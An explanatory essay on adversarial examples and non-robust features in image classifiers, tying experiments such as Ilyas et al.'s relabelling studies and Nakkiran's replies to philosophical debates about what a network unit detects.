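# Adversarial examples, shortcut learning and what the units of an image classifier detect

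## What does it mean to say that a unit in a network detects dogs?

An image classifier is a computer program that takes a digital picture and returns the name of a category, such as "dog" or "ship". Most modern classifiers are artificial neural networks, which consist of many simple numerical elements called units. Researchers often describe a unit in a trained network by the things in the world that seem to activate it, calling one unit a dog detector and another an airplane detector. Two lines of research raise doubts about what a "dog detector" detects. One studies adversarial examples, which are pictures that someone has deliberately altered, usually too slightly for people to notice, so that a network misclassifies them. The other studies shortcuts, which are decision rules that work on the pictures a network learned from but fail when conditions change. Both also raise the question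 of whether describing only the unit's computation, without mentioning dogs, would better explain and predict the network's behaviour. Philosophers of mind have argued since the 1970s over the closely related question of whether what a thought is about depends only on what is inside the thinker's head.

### From pixels to class scores

To a computer, a picture is a list of numbers. A colour image 32 pixels wide and 32 high has three numbers per pixel (for red, green and blue), which makes 3,072 in all. The simplest classifier in Stanford CS231n (2025), a university course on computer vision, multiplies these numbers by a table of weights, adds a constant called a bias for each class, and so arrives at ten scores for ten classes. Batra, in lecture slides on the same method, gives a case small enough to check by hand. The picture has four pixels, with values 56, 231, 24 and 2. The dog class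 has weights 1.5, 1.3, 2.1 and 0 and a bias of 3.2, so the dog score is

1.5 × 56 + 1.3 × 231 + 2.1 × 24 + 0 × 2 + 3.2 = 437.9.

The same arithmetic gives −96.8 for cat and 60.75 for ship, and the classifier outputs "dog". Nothing in the sum refers to dogs, and that row of weights has the label "dog" only because people assigned it.

A neural network is made of layers of units. *Neural Networks*, an introduction for students by Torralba, Isola and Freeman, describes a version in which each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the layer below, adds a bias and applies a simple nonlinear rule, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. The result is the unit's activation. Each layer is therefore a function of the one before it, x<sub>l+1</sub> = f(x<sub>l</sub>, θ<sub>l+1</sub>), where x<sub>l</sub> stands for the activations of layer l and θ<sub>l+1</sub> for the weights and biases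 of the next layer. The weights and biases change during training and then stay fixed. After that, a unit's activation depends only on the picture, so every unit has a definite activation for every possible picture.

The word "unit" can refer to more than a single neuron. Many vision networks apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image, which produces a map of activations called a channel. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) treat each channel as one unit and use its highest activation when they need a single number. A unit can also be a weighted combination of neurons in a layer, known as a direction. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) count any function that takes the network's input and returns one number as a unit.

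A classifier with K classes produces K scores and picks the class with the largest (*Back-Propagation and Networks for Recognition*, Duke University lecture slides). During training, a formula called softmax converts the scores into positive numbers that sum to 1, and a loss measures how far these are from the label that people gave the picture. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the number for the labelled class. The loss is about 0.1 if a picture labelled "dog" gets 0.9 for dog, and about 2.3 if it gets 0.1. An optimiser adjusts all the weights step by step to reduce the average loss over the training pictures.

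Training rewards only a high score for the label that people attached to each example. Any pattern of pixels that tends to accompany the label "dog" will help, whether it comes from the animal, its lead or the lawn behind it. The loss contains no term for pictures outside the training set, so how a network treats those is a by-product of fitting the weights to the training set.

### Output units and hidden units

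The units in the last layer, one per class, are output units. People decide in advance what each should respond to, and training adjusts it towards that target. The units between the pixels and the last layer are hidden units. Nobody assigns them a target, and during training they take on whatever roles help to lower the loss.

A class can have its own output unit without having a matching hidden unit. *Linking in Style* (2024) studied a classifier with output classes for particular dog breeds, including Chihuahua, Pug and Border Collie, and a hidden layer of 2,048 units. When the researchers altered the hidden units one at a time, some changes shifted the predictions for several classes together, while the prediction for Border Collie stayed stable. The classifier has a Border Collie output unit because its designers assigned one to that class, but the prediction did not depend on any single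 hidden unit.

Researchers name hidden units after training, based on the images that activate them. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) showed paid workers the 60 image regions that activated a unit most strongly and asked for the common theme. Bau and colleagues later automated the matching of units to concepts. They examined a network trained to sort pictures into 365 kinds of scene, such as "runway" and "hangar", with no label for airplanes in its training data. Hidden unit 150 nevertheless responded strongly to airplanes. On a separate collection of pictures, a threshold on the unit's peak activation distinguished airplanes from other objects with 85.6% balanced accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

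"Airplane detector" is a distal label, meaning that it describes a unit by something in the world that the unit supposedly detects. On a hidden unit, such a label is a hypothesis that someone formed by looking at examples, whereas an output unit's label records what the unit was intended to detect. If the intended target was "dog", we know what the network was optimised to output on the training pictures, but not how the unit computes that output. An output unit's label is therefore less safe than it can look.

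### Agreement in the data and the mapping as a whole

The difference between a label and a computation has a simple formal statement. Let a(x) be the unit's activation on input x, and let L(x) be 1 when x pictures a dog and 0 otherwise. Pick a threshold t and count the unit as "on" when a(x) > t. Finally, let D be the training distribution, the population of pictures from which the training examples came. Evidence that a unit detects dogs usually has this form:

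for x drawn from D, the unit is on exactly when L(x) = 1, with probability at least 1 − ε,

where ε is some small error rate. The claim that the unit *computes* L is far stronger. It requires the unit to be on exactly when L(x) = 1 for every possible x.

The evidence falls far short of supporting that claim. A 32-by-32 colour image consists of 3,072 numbers, each with 256 possible values, so there are about 10<sup>7398</sup> possible images. The distribution D puts almost all its probability on a tiny fraction of them. Changing what a unit does on the rest would barely change the probability above. Countless different mappings therefore match L equally well on pictures like the training pictures but differ elsewhere. More pictures from D will not distinguish between these mappings, because they only make the estimate of ε more precise.

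Whether a label looks right for a unit depends on whether the data include pictures that distinguish it from other labels. Oikarinen and colleagues give a toy example with six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A unit that responds to pets gives the pattern 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, while the label "dog" gives 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0. The labels "pet" and "dog" differ only on the cat, so without that picture they would fit the unit's behaviour equally well.

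We have reason to expect real networks to use this freedom. Zhou and colleagues point out that the parts of an object that have names, such as a face's eyes, nose and mouth, may not be the ones that matter for recognition, and that an algorithm can use quite different sets of parts and perform about as well. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes the same idea as a common motive for looking inside networks, since success at a task does not show which of many possible methods produced it.

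The same array of pixel values could come from a photograph of a dog, a photograph of a lifelike model dog or, very improbably, a random number generator. The unit's activation would be the same in each case, because it receives only the pixels. No function of the pixels can determine whether a real dog was in front of the camera, so L is best read as a careful human viewer's judgment of what the picture shows.

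Even on that reading, "detects" is imprecise. A chain of causes connects a dog to an activation. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, trace the biological version from the animal through the reflected light to the image on the retina. The activation varies with every link in the chain, so correlation alone does not determine which one the unit detects. Much of machine learning leaves this unspecified. In the most permissive usage that Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) identify across several sciences in *Use and usability*, any non-constant function of the data counts as a representation of the data. A unit that correlates with dogs then represents dogs, but also fur and certain arrangements of light and dark. If a unit represents whatever it varies with, none of its responses can be mistaken. Baker and colleagues note that this usage therefore has no room for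 misrepresentation, in which a state represents something as present when it is not.

### Two senses of "function"

In the mathematical sense, a function is a mapping from inputs to outputs. A unit's intrinsic function maps every possible input to the unit's activation, and the network's weights alone determine it. A high activation for a picture of a wolf is not a mistake in this sense, because it is simply the mapping's value for that picture. People who call it a mistake usually have a second meaning of "function" in mind.

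In the teleological sense, an item's function is the job that explains why selection kept it, such as pumping blood in the case of the heart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the example of a pineal gland that has the function of secreting melatonin even though damage prevents it from secreting any. The mathematical notion of function doesn't allow for this kind of malfunction. If a unit has the teleological function of indicating dogs, its response to the wolf is an error. Several philosophers count learning as a kind of selection. On that view, training could give units teleological functions, but which functions they would have depends on one's theory of what fixes content.

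The intrinsic function also depends on more than the unit itself, so "intrinsic" has to mean intrinsic to the network. Oikarinen and colleagues write the function as f<sub>k</sub><sup>0:l</sup>(x), where the superscript shows that it runs through all the layers from the input up to layer l, which contains unit k. A unit's own weights fix only its response to the layer below. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a tiny network in which one first-layer unit computes x<sub>1</sub> − x<sub>2</sub>, with negative results set to zero, and another computes x<sub>2</sub> − x<sub>1</sub> in the same way. A second-layer unit adds the two activations, so its value is the distance between x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub>. If the first layer is rewired to compare x<sub>1</sub> with x<sub>3</sub>, the second-layer unit keeps its own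 weights, but its value becomes the distance between x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>3</sub>.

### Complete and compact descriptions

A narrow description of a unit mentions only the network and its inputs. In the tiny network, a narrow description can be both complete and short, since "the distance between the first two inputs" covers every case. For a hidden unit in a real classifier, the complete narrow description is the whole mapping, which in practice means the arithmetic of all the layers beneath the unit, with thousands or millions of weights. This description is exactly right about every input, including those unlike anything in the training data, and anyone can use it to predict the unit's activation by running the network. But it is close to useless as an explanation, because it gives no short answer to why the unit responds to one picture and not another.

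A compact narrow description states briefly, but incompletely, which input patterns matter to a unit. An input pattern is an arrangement of pixel values that one can describe without saying what in the world produced it. One such description is "a dark disc surrounded by fine, roughly parallel light strokes". For Oikarinen and colleagues, the goal of explaining a unit is to approximate, in a way people can understand, how its activation depends on the input. "Dogs" is also an approximation of this kind. The choice is therefore between a short description of patterns and a short description of things, and both will be wrong about some inputs.

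Geiger and colleagues offer a test for when a shorter description of a network is faithful. A simple model is an abstraction of a network if intervening on the network and then translating the result into the simple model's terms gives the same result as making the matching intervention in the simple model. By this test, their small thirteen-variable network implements a seven-variable circuit that checks whether the first two inputs match, whether the last two match, and whether those checks agree. A short description can be causally faithful for some inputs without covering others. This circuit takes only zeros and ones, whereas the network accepts any real number, so the circuit is undefined for an input of 0.5.

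It is also hard to write a short description of what a unit detects without referring to things in the world. "Furry texture" and "ear shape" refer to parts of animals, even though they sound like descriptions of patterns alone. Philosophers had the same problem with human concepts. One proposal was to describe the purely internal part of someone's idea of water with a phrase like "the clear, colourless liquid that fills the lakes". Critics replied, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content*, that the meanings of "liquid" and "lake" may also depend on the speaker's surroundings. A description in pixel values avoids the problem but is seldom short.

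### Broad and narrow content

The philosophers' debate is about content, which is what a state represents. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a philosopher's essay for people who study the insides of AI models, distinguishes content from its vehicle, the internal item that carries it. In a classifier, the vehicle would be something like a unit's activation. Finding that activation does not settle whether its content is dogs or just "fluffy looking things".

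Content is broad if it depends partly on the system's surroundings or history, and narrow if it depends only on the system's internal make-up, so that exact duplicates must share it. In Hilary Putnam's standard illustration, a planet called Twin Earth matches Earth in every detail except that its lakes and rivers contain XYZ, a different compound from H<sub>2</sub>O that looks and tastes the same. The year is 1750, and nobody on either planet knows enough chemistry to tell the two apart. Oscar, on Earth, has an exact duplicate on Twin Earth. When Oscar thinks that water is wet, his thought is about H<sub>2</sub>O, while his twin, who has never come across any H<sub>2</sub>O, has a thought about XYZ. Their thoughts differ in broad content even though the two are alike inside. Anything their thoughts have in common as thoughts is narrow content, and philosophers disagree about whether there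 is any.

A network is easy to duplicate by copying its weights. Every copy has the same intrinsic function, wherever it runs and however it got its weights. The copies may or may not also represent the same things, but someone can describe a unit by its intrinsic function without deciding whether they do.

Some philosophers hold that science should ignore differences like those between Oscar and his twin. On this individualist view, which Jerry Fodor defended in the 1980s, a science of the mind should classify states by their causal powers (what they can bring about), and exact duplicates in the same setting would bring about the same things. Jackson and Rey (1998), in *Mind and meaning*, contrast this view with that of the followers of Putnam and Tyler Burge, who deny that psychology can understand an organism in isolation from its environment.

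## What have networks learned that makes adversarial examples possible?

Experiments since 2019 suggest that many adversarial examples work by altering patterns that people cannot see but that predict the correct class. The researchers who discovered adversarial examples in 2013 wrote instead of blind spots in the networks.

### Constructing an adversarial example

Where training changes the weights to lower the loss, an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the picture to raise it. Let x be the picture, y its correct class, δ the list of changes to the pixel values, and b the largest change that the attacker may make to any one value. The attacker looks for

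the δ that maximises loss(x + δ, y), with every entry of δ between −b and b.

For colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, b is often 8/255, or 8 of the 255 steps between a pixel value's minimum and maximum. Some studies instead limit the overall size of δ (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), so the attacker can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little.

A linear classifier shows why such small changes are enough. The four-pixel picture in Batra's lecture had a dog score of 437.9, from weights of 1.5, 1.3, 2.1 and 0. Lowering every pixel value by one step takes only 4.9 off the score. If a picture had 3,072 values and weights of the same average size, moving each value one step in whichever direction lowers the score would reduce it by about 3,760. Random one-step changes would mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by only about 80. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial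 Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the general rule. If each of n pixel values can change by at most b, and the weights have average size m, the score can shift by as much as b × m × n, which grows with the number of pixels even if b stays the same.

Deep networks are not linear, but over tiny distances many of them behave almost as if they were. The gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels then does the job of the weights, since it gives the rate at which the loss rises as each pixel value rises. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues moves every value by the full b in the harmful direction:

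δ = b × sign(∇<sub>x</sub> loss(x, y)).

With b set to a quarter of the range from black to white, one such step made a network misclassify 89.4% of pictures of handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The error rate of a simple linear classifier that distinguished 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%. For that classifier, the harmful pattern is just the signs of its weights, and a person would not connect it with 3s or 7s.

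Stronger attacks take many small steps. After each step, the attacker moves any value past the bound back to the bound and recomputes the gradient. This procedure is called projected gradient descent. To get a particular wrong answer, the attacker lowers the loss for that class instead of raising the loss for the correct one.

### Discovery and transfer

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues chose a wrong class and searched for the smallest change to an image that would produce it. They altered photographs that AlexNet, a leading classifier of the time, had classified correctly, until it output "ostrich" for all of them, although the changes were hard to see. The networks were much more sensitive to these changes than to random noise. When the researchers added random noise to handwritten digits until people could hardly read them, a classifier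 still got 51% right. Adversarial changes about one sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero.

They also found that adversarial examples transfer, meaning that an example made for one network often fools others. In their most demanding test, they split 60,000 training digits in half and trained a network on each half. Test digits altered just enough to fool the first network raised the second network's error rate only to 5.9%, compared with 2.4% for random noise of the same size. When they enlarged the same alterations by a little over half, the error rate rose to 43%, while equally large noise left it at 2.7%. The two networks shared no training pictures, so memorised details of particular pictures could not explain the result.

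In an early interpretation, Goodfellow and colleagues took adversarial examples to suggest that classifiers "are not learning the true underlying concepts that determine the correct output label". They attributed both the examples and their transfer between networks to the networks' near-linear behaviour. This explains how many tiny changes can add up, but not why networks give weight to such faint patterns.

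### How robust image models are in 2026

Adversarial training is the most widely studied defence. Developers attack each picture during training and adjust the weights to lower the loss on the altered version. This minimises the average of the worst loss an attacker can find for each picture within the bound, whereas ordinary training minimises the average loss on the unaltered pictures.

Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that a network still classifies correctly under attack. The public leaderboard RobustBench measures it with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. The result is an upper bound on the network's true robust accuracy, because a stronger attack might succeed where these fail.

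*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 adversarially trained models on the leaderboard with ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, the most robust model classifies 93.6% of unaltered test pictures correctly and 75.28% under attack with b = 8/255. The best ordinary model reaches 99.5% on unaltered pictures. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, four strong models tested in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) scored 71% to 80% on unaltered pictures and 42% to 62% under attack with b = 4/255. Ordinary training gives almost no protection. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports a robust accuracy of 0% for an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% accuracy on unaltered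 pictures.

Salvatore and colleagues also searched from random noise instead of real photographs, following the gradient until a network gave a chosen class a probability above 0.9. They repeated this many times and estimated how many independent directions the resulting pictures varied in. For the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the pictures varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 possible directions, whereas real photographs of a single class varied in about 10. So almost every starting point was close to an image that the network confidently classified as a cat, for example, but that looked like noise. For the most robust networks, the number of directions was about 250. In one of these networks, a few of the classes with the fewest directions, including dog, produced pictures that people could recognise.

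A network can be robust to small changes and still draw the boundary between classes in a different place than people do. Reznik and colleagues generated 1,008 pictures, each designed to make two of four robust ImageNet classifiers give different answers, and asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. Each of the four classifiers agreed with people about half the time. The average over the four had to be 50%, because exactly one classifier in each pair matched each human choice. A fairer test used 17 other robust models that weren't involved in making the pictures. These agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

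### A case small enough to calculate

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, devised an artificial task that shows how training can produce a fragile rule even when nothing goes wrong. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. It has one strong feature, which equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise, and many weak features, say 900, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0.1 × y and standard deviation 1.

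A single weak feature is nearly useless on its own, since its sign matches the label only about 54% of the time. The average of 900 such features still has a mean of 0.1 in the direction of the label, but its standard deviation is 1/√900, or about 0.033. The average has the wrong sign only when it falls more than three standard deviations below its mean, which happens about 0.1% of the time.

Suppose an attacker can shift every feature by up to 0.2 against the label. Each weak feature then has a mean of 0.1 in the wrong direction, and the average is right only about 0.1% of the time. The strong feature moves from 1 to 0.8, or from −1 to −0.8, so its sign stays the same.

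| Rule | Correct on unaltered data | Correct after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of the strong feature | 95% | 95% |
| Sign of one weak feature | 54% | 46% |
| Sign of the average of 900 weak features | 99.9% | 0.1% |

Training for accuracy leads to the fragile rule because that rule achieves a lower loss. A classifier that uses only the strong feature cannot get its average cross-entropy loss below about 0.20, while one that uses the weak features can get below 0.01. The most accurate rule uses both kinds of feature and is correct about 99.95% of the time, but it relies so heavily on the weak features that shifting them brings its accuracy below 1%.

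Tsipras and colleagues proved that more data would not help. After the shift, an example whose true label is +1 and whose strong feature is correct has the same statistics as an unaltered example whose label is −1 and whose strong feature is wrong. A rule with 99% accuracy on unaltered data can misclassify at most a fifth of the 5% of examples in which the strong feature is wrong, because that fifth is 1% of all examples. It must go against the strong feature in the rest. It will then do the same in at least four fifths of the shifted examples in which the strong feature is right. Those examples are 95% of the total, and the rule classifies at most a fifth of them correctly, or 19% of all examples. In general, a rule with an error rate of e on unaltered data has a robust accuracy of at most 19 × e in this task.

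Adversarial training scores each rule on the shifted data, where the strong feature is 95% accurate and the weak features are 0.1% accurate. Relying on the strong feature lowers accuracy on unaltered data by about five points. Whether robustness requires such a loss on real images is disputed, since the artificial task was designed so that no rule is both accurate and robust. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that pictures from different classes in the standard collections are different enough for a classifier to be both, and that the losses seen in practice come from current training methods. The argument from the weak features holds even if such a classifier is possible, because ordinary training does not favor a robust rule over an equally accurate fragile one.

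### Useful and robustly useful features

To look for something like the weak features in real pictures, one needs a definition that applies to pictures. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function f that takes an input and returns one number. Every unit in a network is a feature in this sense. They rescale each feature so that over the data distribution D it has mean 0 and variance 1, and give their definitions for two classes labelled +1 and −1. For some ρ greater than 0, a feature is ρ-useful if

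E<sub>(x,y)~D</sub>[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ,

which says that f tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other. It is γ-robustly useful if the same holds, with γ in place of ρ, after the attacker has done the worst that the bound allows:

E<sub>(x,y)~D</sub>[ min<sub>δ</sub> y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ.

A feature that meets the first condition, but fails the second for every γ of zero or more, is useful and non-robust.

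In the artificial task, the strong feature has a usefulness of 0.9, which the attack reduces to 0.7. The average of the weak features, suitably rescaled, has a usefulness of about 0.95, which the attack reduces to −0.95. Ordinary training takes account only of usefulness before the attack. Under the definitions, a feature need not be visible to people. It may be an ear or a tail, or a faint texture spread over the whole picture.

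### Training on pictures that look mislabelled

Ilyas and colleagues then asked whether real collections of pictures contain useful non-robust features. If they do, a network should be able to learn from those features alone. They trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10 and used it to alter every training picture. For each picture, they chose a target class, made a small adversarial change that led the network to output that class, and replaced the picture's label with the target. Spread evenly over the picture's 3,072 values, the change would be about two of the 255 steps for each value. To a person, the new collection looks like ordinary pictures with wrong labels. They trained a new network from scratch on this collection and tested it on unaltered test pictures with correct labels.

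In one version they picked the targets at random, so what people could see in a picture had almost no connection with its label. The new network classified 63.3% of the test pictures correctly, compared with 95.3% for ordinary training and 10% for guessing. Traces of visible features may have leaked into the altered pictures and contributed to this result, but their contribution was small according to an analysis by Gabriel Goh.

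A second version of the experiment rules out help from visible features. Each class had a fixed target, the next class in the list. In the usual order of CIFAR-10, this meant that all the pictures labelled "dog" showed deer, and all the pictures of dogs were labelled "frog". A network that learned from visible appearance would answer "frog" when tested on a dog. Instead, the new network classified 43.7% of test pictures correctly across the ten classes. It had never been trained on a picture of a dog labelled "dog", and it learned that label's faint patterns from altered pictures of deer.

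The researchers repeated both versions on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's classes into nine broad ones, and obtained 87.9% accuracy with random targets and 64.4% with fixed ones. The broad classes are very unequal in size, since 118 of the 203 ImageNet classes they contain are dog breeds. CIFAR-10 is the cleaner test because its ten classes are equal in size.

These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial changes are meaningless noise that happens to cause errors in one network, because a second network could learn nothing about unaltered photographs from such noise. The results do not show that every adversarial example depends on a useful feature. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes the examples that depend on useful features from "adversarial bugs", which do not.

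### Training on pictures without non-robust features

The other experiment worked in the opposite direction, by removing fragile features from the data. If those features make networks fragile, ordinary training without them should produce a more robust network. Nobody can list a photograph's features and delete some of them, so Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network as a filter. For each training picture, they recorded the activations in that network's second-to-last layer. They then adjusted the pixels of a random, unrelated picture over 1,000 steps until it produced nearly the same activations, and gave the result the first picture's label. Anything the robust network did not respond to now came from the unrelated picture, so it had no systematic connection with the label.

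As a control, they built a second collection in the same way but with an ordinary network as the filter. They used ordinary training to train new networks on each collection and tested them on the original CIFAR-10 test pictures. The attacks limited the overall size of the change to 0.25 or 0.5, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Training | Unaltered | Attack of size 0.25 | Attack of size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
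| Ordinary, on original pictures | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0% |
| Adversarial, on original pictures | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, on pictures filtered through a robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, on pictures filtered through an ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0% |

Ordinary training produced a much more robust network when the data had first been filtered through the robust network. The control showed that the filtering procedure alone adds no robustness, so much of the fragility must come from the data. The new network was still much less robust than the adversarially trained one (21.85% against 70.90% under the stronger attack). The filter is only approximate, because the researchers could match the features that the robust network used but could not check that all the others had become useless.

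### The explanation of transfer

If non-robust features are properties of the data, two networks trained on separate samples from the same distribution will probably learn many of the same ones. An attacker who reverses those features for one network then also reverses them for the other. The artificial task is the clearest example, since the attacker shifts every weak feature against the label without knowing anything about the classifier.

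Ilyas and colleagues tested a consequence of this explanation. They trained networks of five different designs on the deliberately mislabelled collection made with a ResNet-50, then measured their accuracy on the original test pictures. Designs that scored higher should be the ones that pick up features similar to the ResNet-50's, so the ResNet-50's adversarial examples should also fool ordinarily trained networks of those designs more often. The results matched this prediction. Five designs are a small sample, and the correlation could have other causes, but the prediction could easily have failed.

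Transfer interests philosophers because it suggests that the features are not peculiar to one network. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) accepts the explanation and examines whether such features are real aspects of the world.

### Non-robust features in unaltered photographs

All this evidence comes from manipulated pictures. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for the influence of non-robust features in unaltered pictures by comparing an ordinary network with an adversarially trained one of the same design on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. Both networks were right on 66% of the photographs, and both were wrong on 20%. Only the ordinary network was right on 10%, and only the adversarially trained one on 4%. If non-robust features explain the difference, they helped the ordinary network more than twice as often as they misled it.

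To check this interpretation, Zhang and colleagues removed the finest detail from the photographs. Strong filtering reduced the ordinary network's accuracy from 100% to 23.7% on photographs that only it had classified correctly. Milder filtering raised its accuracy from 0% to 31.8% on photographs that only the robust network had classified correctly. Selection explains part of both changes, because accuracy can't rise above 100% or fall below 0%. On photographs that both networks had classified correctly, the same milder filtering reduced accuracy from 100% to 85.1%.

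In a further experiment, the researchers transplanted the fine detail of a misleading photograph onto another photograph, and the wrong answer carried over in only 0.17% of cases. The fine detail had its effect only in combination with the layout of its own picture. A non-robust feature therefore doesn't act like a watermark that pushes the classifier towards "dog" wherever it appears, and it may be hard to describe briefly as an input pattern.

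### Medical images and corrupted images

Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, repeated the experiment with random targets on five collections of medical images to test whether the result extends beyond everyday photographs. To a trained specialist, the training images would have looked unchanged and wrongly labelled. In all five collections, networks trained only on non-robust features scored well above chance on the original test images. Accuracy was 59% on PathMNIST, a collection of microscope images of tissue, where guessing gives 11%. On the two-class PneumoniaMNIST, it was 82%, where guessing gives 50%.

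They also compared ordinary and adversarially trained networks on unattacked images corrupted by blur, noise, contrast changes or compression. These count as out-of-distribution data because the training images had no such corruption. On clean PathMNIST images, the ordinary networks were more accurate, with 89% against 76%. On corrupted ones, their accuracy fell to 25%, while the adversarially trained networks reached 46%. The reversal was larger on OctMNIST, another of the five collections, where the ordinary networks scored 83% against 73% on clean images but 28% against 61% on corrupted ones. PneumoniaMNIST was the exception, because adversarial training gave no advantage on its corrupted images.

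Mouton and colleagues attribute the ordinary networks' loss of accuracy to their reliance on non-robust features. Supporting this, networks trained on those features alone also lost most of their accuracy under corruption, again except on PneumoniaMNIST. The evidence is limited because the corruptions were artificial, the images measured only 32 by 32 pixels, and every network had the same design. The researchers also did not train any network on corrupted images, which might have narrowed the gap. Still, the result extends the problem beyond deliberate attacks, since patterns that help on data like the training data can reduce accuracy when the images merely get blurrier.

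### What drives a "dog" response

A dog output can be almost perfectly accurate on ordinary test pictures even when it is partly driven by a pattern that no person can see. The network trained on relabelled deer shows that such patterns can sometimes produce the correct answer with no help from a dog's visible appearance. They are regularities in the data that are also found in new pictures, and other networks learn them too. The label "dog detector" is therefore misleading. The output does correlate with dogs in the training distribution, but someone who hears the label will assume that it depends on ears, fur and muzzles, and will expect it to persist through any change that leaves those intact.

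The experiments give less evidence about where the regularity comes from. Ilyas and colleagues tested their networks on pictures from the same collections as the training pictures, so a faint pattern that accompanies the label might come from the animals, or equally from the cameras, the usual backgrounds or the method used to shrink the photographs to 32 by 32 pixels. A pattern from any of these sources would raise accuracy on the test set just as well, but calling it a sign of dogs would be justified only if it came from the animals.

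## Is every adversarial example a learned feature, or are some of them errors?

Suppose an attacker slightly alters a picture of a cat, and a classifier's dog unit responds. The alteration may have added a faint pattern that the network learned to use because it accompanies the label "dog" in ordinary photographs. If so, an accurate description of what the unit detects must include that pattern. But the alteration may instead have exploited a quirk in one network's weights that has no connection with dogs in any photograph. The unit may then only be misfiring, and the pattern would not belong in its description. Ilyas and colleagues showed that standard attacks exploit useful patterns, but not that every adversarial example depends on one.

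### Adversarial examples that fool only one network

In 2019 the online journal *Distill* published several comments on their work, together with replies. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed how to make adversarial examples without adding useful features of the wrong class. Ordinary attacks tend to add some. If an attacker pushes a picture of a dog towards "plane", for example, the gradient may make the picture bluer, because planes usually appear against the sky. To avoid this, Nakkiran trained ten more networks of the same design from different random starting weights. He then looked for the alteration δ that minimises

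loss of the attacked network on (x + δ, target class) + average loss of the other ten on (x + δ, correct class).

The first term rewards fooling the attacked network, and the second rewards keeping the other networks' predictions correct. With changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value on CIFAR-10, these examples fooled the attacked network 98.6% of the time but led a newly trained network to the same wrong class 0.8% of the time. For ordinary attacks, the figures were 99.6% and 52.1%.

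Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-target experiment of Ilyas and colleagues, in which each altered picture is labeled with the class that follows its true class in the list. A network trained on these pictures will classify unaltered test pictures correctly if it learned from the alterations, but will give the next class if it learned from visible appearance.

| Training pictures altered by | Test answers: correct class | Test answers: next class in the list |
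|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attack | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack | 2.5% | 75.9% |

The network trained on Nakkiran's pictures learned almost entirely from their visible appearance, so the alterations gave it no usable information about the target class. Nakkiran calls such examples bugs, and they are easy to make for an ordinary classifier.

Nakkiran also showed that a network can become fragile when its training data contains no fragile patterns. His pictures were entirely black or entirely white apart from slight noise, and one label in ten was wrong. With black at −1 and white at 1, a simple rule based on brightness can withstand changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel. He trained a network on 10,000 of these pictures until it fitted nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 was then enough to reverse its answer on almost every test picture. The network was robust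 when he stopped after one pass through the data, and became fragile as it went on to fit the wrong labels.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) that they had never meant to deny that bugs exist. Their thesis was that fixing the bugs would not be enough, because networks would still rely on useful non-robust features. They also took Nakkiran's result as further evidence of a link between transfer and useful features, since a new network trained on the examples that did not transfer learned nothing from them.

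Nakkiran's objection, which is harder to answer, is that every data distribution has non-robust features under their definition. For any robust feature f, one can define a second feature that equals f on every picture the distribution can produce but has the opposite sign on pictures right beside them. The second feature is just as useful as f, yet a tiny change to the picture reverses its sign. So a feature can meet the definition because of its values on pictures that never occur, even if there is no faint pattern in the pictures that do. The relabelling experiments are better evidence of such patterns than the definition is, because a new network would learn nothing about real photographs from a sign reversal of this kind.

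### Learning from another network's mistakes

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, questioned what the relabelling experiments show. He trained a network on CIFAR-10 for only two passes, and it classified 63.1% of test pictures correctly. He then used it to label all 50,000 training pictures and discarded every picture it got right. This left 18,768 unaltered pictures, all with wrong labels. He trained a new network on only these pictures, and it classified 49.7% of the test pictures correctly.

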